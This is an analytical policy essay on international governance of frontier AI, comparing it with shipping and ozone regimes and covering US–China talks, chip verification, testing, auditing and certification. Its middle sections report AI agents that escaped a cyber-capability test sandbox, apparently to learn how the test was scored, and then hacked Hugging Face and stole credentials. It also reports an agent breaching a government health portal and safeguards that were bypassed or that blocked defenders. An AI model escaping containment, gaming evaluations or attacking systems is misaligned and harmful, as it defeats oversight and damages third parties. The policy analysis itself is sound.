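Chatham House, a London think tank, argues that the obstacles to cooperation on AI are structural. The United States hosts most of the largest AI companies and can regulate them at home, so it gains little from a treaty that constrains them. China cannot accept inspections that would give outsiders access to its developers' training methods or model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Middle powers want access to the technology more than they want strict rules. International bodies cannot enforce decisions, and regulators lack the computers and staff to check what companies tell them. The EU allocated about €1 billion to implement and enforce its AI Act, while industry estimates put the largest cloud companies' capital spending for 2026 at $527 billion.

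On this view, a lasting system may come only after a crisis has made inaction more expensive than cooperation.

Aleksei Turobov of Cambridge University's Bennett School is much more hopeful. *Beyond the AI arms race* (Turobov, 2026) draws on 1,041 policy documents produced over a decade by international bodies, including the UN, the OECD, NATO, the African Union and the G20. He found that the bodies had arrived at similar priorities, such as accountability for algorithms, data protection and help for workers, although he had expected them to divide along geopolitical lines.

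To make AI decisions transparent, the Asia-Pacific forum APEC relies on officials to authorise systems before use, while the Southeast Asian association ASEAN wants people to know when AI affects a decision about them. Turobov regards these methods as "functionally equivalent" because both let people examine and challenge a decision. He thinks this kind of convergence is more durable than a negotiated deal, since each body reached its position for its own reasons and no single government can cancel them all.

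The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Chatham House is mainly concerned with enforceable limits and Turobov with shared aims. His evidence is also limited to what institutions write, which may differ from what their members do. The priorities he lists are mostly about everyday uses of AI. Even when two laboratories share an aim, they may not use the same test. Two methods of explaining a loan decision can reasonably count as equivalent, but two tests of whether a model can design a pathogen are not equivalent if a model can pass one and fail the other.

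Washington and Beijing have at least agreed to warn each other of incidents and compare testing practices, so Chatham House's claim that rivalry has brought global talks on AI to a standstill now looks too strong. Its narrower claim about enforcement has held up, because nothing the two governments have announced lets either verify what the other does. Whether a crisis will bring cooperation, as Chatham House expects, depends on the kind of crisis. An accident that frightened both governments might do so, but a confrontation over Taiwan or chips could close the channel for incident warnings just when an accident made it necessary.

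## How frontier AI differs from shipping and environmental governance

The rules for ships and ozone-depleting chemicals lasted partly because ships must call at foreign ports and CFCs drift into air that other countries can sample. Frontier AI is easier to keep within one country and harder to observe, and the two leading countries are rivals. Partial replacements exist for most of the mechanisms that AI lacks, but few have been seriously tested.

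### Access to foreign ports and markets

Port state control works even where the flag state is careless, because a tanker that no foreign port will admit earns very little. An AI developer, by contrast, can train a model at home, sell it to domestic customers and supply its own government. If the United States or China abandoned a shared AI standard, other countries could refuse to buy that country's models but could not stop it from building or using them.

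Countries can enforce AI rules partly by controlling access to their markets, much as they enforce shipping rules by controlling access to their ports. Developers that sell in Europe have to follow the EU's AI Act, for example. But a country cannot turn away a model file as easily as a ship. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, point out that running an advanced model takes much less computing power than creating one. Many groups that could not build a frontier model could therefore use a stolen copy, or one whose developer had published the weights.

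Advanced chips are probably a better replacement, because developers in both countries need them and only a few companies make them. US controls depend mainly on where the buyer is and how powerful the chip is, so a Chinese developer does not gain access to them by making its models safer. A bargain like the oil price cap would let a developer buy chips as long as it followed agreed safety rules. Washington has negotiated with Beijing over chip sales, but it does not appear to have offered chips in return for safety measures.

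### Observability

Scientists in South Korea and Japan helped trace CFC-11 emissions to eastern China without Beijing's permission, but a training run releases no similar gas that would reveal it. Satellites can photograph a large data centre, and its cooling equipment gives a rough idea of its size, but the images do not show whether the computers are training a new model or running an old one. Copying a model's weights may leave no trace outside the computers involved.

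A government that cannot tell whether its rival is complying has a reason to break the rules first. Counting chips could reduce that uncertainty. Trager and colleagues propose that governments license any model whose training takes more than about 10<sup>24</sup> calculations, and any data centre with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Data centres would account for every chip and report customers who train frontier models. Regulators would check that the training took place on the declared hardware.

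A simple calculation shows how the two limits relate. If training takes *C* calculations on *N* chips, and each chip can do *r* calculations a second but achieves only a share *u* of that speed in practice, the training lasts

*T* = *C* / (*N* × *r* × *u*)

seconds. With *r* at 10<sup>15</sup> and *u* at 0.4, 1,000 chips need 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days, for 10<sup>24</sup> calculations. A developer could avoid the data centre limit by using 500 chips for two months.

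The limit for models is already low by current standards. The calculations used to train Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, from 2024, were about 38 times the limit and would occupy 1,000 chips for three years. Training a model of that size in a few months requires a much larger data centre, which is harder to hide.

Better algorithms make this method less effective because they let developers reach the same capability with fewer chips. Methods for verifying the use of computing hardware are also "nascent" and would have to withstand physical tampering, according to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025).

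### Export controls on the regulated technology

Few governments saw refrigerators or cargo ships as the key to national power, but the United States sees AI that way. It therefore restricts China's access to AI chips, which makes the Chinese government suspicious of American safety proposals.

The US delegation ran into this problem in Geneva in May 2024. The Los Angeles Times interviewed four people who attended for *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), and reported that the Chinese side dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap".

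American policy since then has made it harder to tell safety from rivalry. *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the Trump administration used export controls to block the distribution of two Anthropic models, after someone found a way around one model's safeguards against cyber misuse. The administration acted for safety reasons, but it used the same legal tool that Washington uses to hold China back.

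Rivals can still agree where no trade advantage is at stake. In November 2024, six months after the Geneva talks, Biden and Xi agreed that humans would keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. Bucknall and colleagues give an older example from the early 1960s, when the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic design of locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Both countries were safer if neither had an accidental detonation, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets. An AI agreement would be easier to protect from the chip dispute if it were similarly narrow.

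### Tests for dangerous capabilities

Two surveyors who measure the thickness of a ship's steel will get much the same result, but tests of AI models are less reliable. A model may score well because its training data included the test questions, or badly because the testers did not know how to bring out its full abilities. Bucknall and colleagues note that simply telling language models to "think step by step" greatly improved their results on many tasks. A poor result is therefore weak evidence that a model is harmless.

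Two governments could test the same model, reach different conclusions and each suspect the other of bad faith. A standard would hold up better if it specified how testers should work and what they must report, and kept the test questions in a separate list that experts could replace.

Testing itself also carries risk, because measuring a model's full ability can mean turning off its safeguards. In July 2026, models that had escaped from a test attacked the AI company Hugging Face. *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026), an analysis of the attack by the law firm HSF Kramer, calls evaluation "a risk-bearing activity".

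### How quickly a standard could go out of date

ISO says a standard usually takes about three years from proposal to publication, though its rules let committees choose tracks of 18, 24 or 36 months.

METR, an American research organisation, measures AI progress by a "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes 50 per cent of the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the doubling time at about seven months over 2019–2025. Progress has since been faster. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) gave a doubling time of roughly four months, and Britain's AI Security Institute estimated 4.2 months in May 2026 for a stricter version that requires success 80 per cent of the time.

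If the horizon doubles every *d* months, then over *t* months it grows by a factor of

2<sup>*t*/*d*</sup>

A 36-month cycle contains nine doublings of four months, and 2<sup>9</sup> is 512. With seven-month doublings the growth is about 35-fold. Faster procedures reduce the gap considerably:

| Procedure | Months | Growth if horizons double every 4 months | Growth if they double every 7 months |
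|---|---|---|---|
| ISO's longest standard track | 36 | 512-fold | 35-fold |
| ISO's shortest standard track | 18 | 23-fold | 6-fold |
| IMO tacit acceptance, minimum time from adoption to entry into force | 16 | 16-fold | 5-fold |
| Montreal Protocol adjustment, from notification to entry into force | 6 | 3-fold | 2-fold |

The last two rows leave out the time that governments need to negotiate the text, which can be years.

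The 512-fold figure is very sensitive to the doubling time. A doubling time of 4.2 months gives 380-fold growth, and one of 89 days, METR's estimate for the period since 2024, gives about 5,000-fold. The starting point is also uncertain, because METR considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours, which the best models had reached by spring 2026. Starting from 16 hours, 512-fold growth would mean models could do tasks that take a person about four years of full-time work, while 35-fold growth would mean tasks of about 14 weeks. METR's current tests could not confirm growth of either size. Progress could also slow if chips, electricity or money run short.

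A model with a horizon 512 times longer does not pose 512 times the danger, because the tests consist largely of software tasks and a model that fails half the time is of limited use for many purposes. But even at the slower rate, a fixed set of test tasks would probably be obsolete before ISO published it.

Governments could put definitions and reporting duties in a text that changes slowly, and tests and thresholds in an annex that a majority can revise within months. MARPOL and the Montreal Protocol work roughly this way. The drawback is that a government may have to accept a threshold it voted against, which the United States fought hard to avoid at the IMO.

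### A few companies in two countries

Nearly all the most capable models come from a few American and Chinese companies. Having so few producers should make an agreement easier to negotiate, as it did for CFCs, which a small number of chemical companies made.

An agreement on frontier AI would be more fragile, once reached, than one on shipping. International Maritime Organization members could keep writing rules if any one country left, but an AI standard that lost the United States or China would no longer cover much of the frontier. Other governments have little power to bring either country back. The policy writer Anton Leicht argues in *The Early Death of International AI Governance* that middle powers will avoid any process that annoys Washington, for fear of losing access to American chips and models.

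The International Atomic Energy Agency deals with a similar imbalance by reserving seats on its board for members with the most advanced nuclear technology. Trager and colleagues suggest doing the same for AI and passing seats to other countries as their industries catch up. Leading states would have more reason to stay, though other states might think the body serves the countries it is supposed to regulate.

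### Auditors and insurers

Few organisations can examine a frontier model in depth. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI asked two of them, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that they wrote a 91-page analysis, but that OpenAI had asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July.

AI auditors are weaker than the classification societies that inspect ships because a developer could usually release a model that an auditor had refused to approve, whereas a ship struggles to trade without certification from one of these societies. Payment does not explain the difference, since shipowners choose and pay their classification societies just as developers choose and pay their auditors.

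Insurers could change this by making cover depend on an audit, but it is unclear how much of AI losses, if any, they cover now. HSF Kramer advises companies that use AI agents to check whether their insurance would pay for damage an agent does to others, and some insurers have begun to exclude AI losses from ordinary business policies.

Even a strong system of auditors would be as vulnerable to sanctions as the firms that certify companies under ISO/IEC 42001. METR and Redwood are American, and a US government order could stop them from working with Chinese developers. Governments could exempt safety audits from sanctions in advance, since existing exemptions cover only the writing of standards. Developers could also use auditors from more than one country, so that no single government could block all of them.

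### No safe substitute to sell

DuPont came to support limits on CFCs partly because it expected to sell the replacements. No company has a safe product that does everything a frontier model does, so none stands to gain in the same way from a ban on dangerous models.

Some safety methods also make models more useful. Bucknall and colleagues mention reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train the model to produce answers that people prefer. Companies need no treaty to adopt methods like this. But governments are wary of sharing them, because a rival that receives a safety technique may also get a better model.

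Other safeguards drive customers away. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack on its systems, safeguards on leading commercial models blocked requests to examine the malicious code because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. According to Forlini, the company instead used GLM 5.2, an open model from Beijing-based Z.ai, to go through more than 17,000 log entries. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, concluded that American companies should not limit their models on tasks that Chinese models readily perform.

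The case is a little weaker than Sacks suggests. Hugging Face did not present its experience as an argument against safeguards on commercial models, and developers could give verified defenders a less restricted version. Still, companies that followed a standard requiring strict safeguards would lose some business, so they would need to know that their competitors faced the same limits.

### Was the Hugging Face attack a cross-border incident?

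AI does resemble air pollution in one respect, which is that the harm can reach other countries. Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024) describes how someone in a second country could misuse a model from the first to harm a third. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how such harm could happen without anyone intending it. HSF Kramer, which relies on the two companies' early statements, describes these steps:

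1. OpenAI switched off some safety filters in order to measure how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. It closed the test environment to the internet except for a tool that installed software packages.
2. The models found an unknown flaw in that tool and used it to get out. They moved through OpenAI's research systems until they reached a machine with internet access.
3. A malicious dataset caused Hugging Face's own computers to run the attackers' code.
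4. The agents took control of a server, collected passwords and access keys, and spread through other internal systems over a weekend.

OpenAI first thought the agents were looking for the solutions to the test. METR later concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

The attack is weak evidence of cross-border harm because OpenAI and Hugging Face are both based in the United States. A later incident is a better example. According to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Australia said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government portal for health data.

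The Hugging Face case shows what an international warning system would have to handle. OpenAI said it didn't know about the attack until Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and it took another five days to announce that the agents were its own. If governments had used a channel only to pass on developers' warnings, they would have had nothing to send at first. If the victim had been a Chinese hospital, officials in Beijing might have spent those days wondering whether the US government was behind the attack. The US–China channel would therefore need to let the victim's government ask whether an attack came from the other side's developers, and get a quick answer.

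Incident-reporting laws may help. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce this on 2 August 2026, about two weeks after Hugging Face's announcement. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that the United States and China would each need a similar domestic requirement before they could agree on when to notify each other.

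### A shared interest in preventing misuse

Neither the United States nor China gains if criminals or terrorists use AI to shut down its hospitals. Before the September 2026 summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides had discussed cyberattacks by non-state groups and AI agents that escape control, according to the Arabic news site Arab48. In November, he said he expected them to exchange practices for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

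Alarm about one AI model seems to have brought the United States and China together. Sullivan said the Trump administration had shown little interest in AI talks when it took office. The Los Angeles Times reports that both governments changed their approach in spring 2026, after Anthropic revealed Mythos, a model exceptionally good at breaking into computer systems. That May, the policy analyst Aalok Mehta still saw "almost no support" among US policymakers for formal talks with China on AI governance. Four months later, the two governments had agreed on a dialogue.

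This shared interest is limited. Both states want to keep powerful cyber tools away from criminals, but each also wants them for itself. They can more easily agree to report accidents and protect model weights from theft by third parties than to stop building the models. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former US security official, said that the modest results of the September summit might already be close to the most the relationship would allow. He argued that China is near enough to the lead to believe it can catch up.

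### Certifying countries and tying trade to certification

Trager and colleagues want to recreate for AI the pressure that ports and airports put on careless governments. Their plan is for an International AI Organization that would certify countries, not companies:

1. Governments agree on minimum safety standards for civilian AI.
2. Each country writes them into its own law, and its own regulator licenses developers and data centres.
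3. The organisation audits the country's laws and regulator, much as ICAO audits aviation authorities.
4. Certified countries refuse imports that contain or depend on AI from uncertified ones. They can also refuse to export chips to them.

In a stricter version, a country would have to adopt these trade restrictions to be certified. Governments normally prefer to leave punishment to others, but under this rule, a government that refused to enforce the restrictions would risk losing its own access to the market.

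The plan has an important advantage for rivals, because foreign inspectors would not need to see a company's weights or training methods. It would also make private auditors less important, so sanctions on them would do less damage. But a certificate would be only as trustworthy as the national regulator behind it. Russian tankers pose the same problem, because their flag state, surveyor and insurer may all answer to one government.

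Restrictions on imports of goods made using uncertified AI models would be hard to enforce. Customs officers can find a banned chip, but they cannot tell whether engineers used an uncertified model to design a car. The parties to the Montreal Protocol faced a similar problem in 1993, when they considered banning goods that non-members had made with CFCs but that no longer contained any, such as electronics cleaned with them. They decided that this was not feasible. Restrictions on chips and on direct sales of AI services would be more practical.

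It is also unclear why China would join. Trager and colleagues say certification would probably be necessary for access to restricted chips but not sufficient, since exporters have other reasons for their controls. China could therefore accept the audits and still not get the chips. The United States has even less to gain while it controls much of the chip supply. If it stayed out, members would have to block the American models their own companies use, and Washington might respond with threats, as it did over shipping emissions.

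Trager and colleagues acknowledge that one key country's departure could set off a series of others. They suggest that a smaller group might start and let others join later. Such a group could develop audits and share regulators, but without either leading country it would have little effect on how companies build frontier models.

### Safety research that rivals could share

Bucknall and colleagues ask a more modest question, which is what the United States and China could work on together without endangering themselves. They consider whether joint research would advance dangerous capabilities generally, help the rival catch up, reveal secrets or give the rival an opportunity for sabotage. They apply these tests to four areas:

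| Area | Example | Main risks |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Confirming how much computing power a developer used | Inspectors learn about hardware and security, or a partner builds in a hidden way to cheat |
| Protocols | A common definition of an AI incident | Governments or companies bend the rules in their own favour |
| Infrastructure | A shared computer cluster for safety research | A partner uses it to build harmful systems or tampers with it |
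| Evaluations | A test of a model's ability to attack computer networks | The test reveals weaknesses in national defences or ways to get more out of a model |

They consider verification and protocols the easier areas. Protocols mostly record what everyone already knows, and a verification tool can confirm a claim without revealing much else. The Open Skies Treaty of 1992 applied this principle by letting members fly over each other's territory only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution.

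These are the researchers' judgements, and they did not try to measure how much good each kind of cooperation would do, so the safest topics may not be the most useful. A shared definition of an incident reveals almost nothing, but it would not by itself have prevented the Hugging Face attack. It would still make the US–China warning channel more useful, because officials would know what to report.

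The study also suggests which testing practices the two governments could share in the exchange that Bessent expects. They could safely compare how they isolate a model during a test, how many times they repeat the test and how they record the results. They would probably not share their questions about weapons or their methods for drawing out a model's full ability.

### Leicht's case against building institutions in advance

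Leicht thinks most plans for new AI institutions are a poor use of effort. Like Chatham House, he argues that the United States would gain little from a treaty and that verification would expose developers' secrets. Governments also disagree about how important AI will be, and they may change their minds while negotiating a treaty. He notes that the EU's AI Act started as technical consumer legislation and almost failed when AI became a major political issue.

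He expects narrow agreements to follow shocks such as a cyberattack or an expensive arms race. Governments should therefore have short, separate proposals ready for leaders to adopt quickly. His precedents are the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, which paused a race to build warships once Britain could no longer afford it, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran.

The events of 2026 support much of Leicht's argument. Washington and Beijing returned to the subject after Mythos alarmed them both, and their agreement was narrow and bilateral. But he seems to have been wrong that a "wake-up call" was becoming less likely to change governments' minds.

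Leicht's examples are less encouraging about durability. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the naval treaty, which expired two years later. The United States left the Iran deal in 2018, less than three years after it took effect. Leicht admits that the Iran deal did not last and concludes that governments should prepare better.

The ozone regime suggests that some of that preparation should be institutional. Governments adopted the Vienna Convention, a framework treaty with no limits on CFCs, in March 1985. British scientists published their discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole two months later. The convention gave governments a place to negotiate the Montreal Protocol, which they did within two and a half years. This history counts against waiting for a crisis before building any institutions, but it cannot show that an AI treaty would succeed, because ozone was an easier problem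 than AI in most ways.

Leicht disagrees with Trager's group more about the scale of preparation than about whether to prepare. A common incident form, a list of contacts and a tested method for counting chips would fit Leicht's approach, and an international organisation could later take them over. None of these would require either government to open its laboratories or accept a majority vote.
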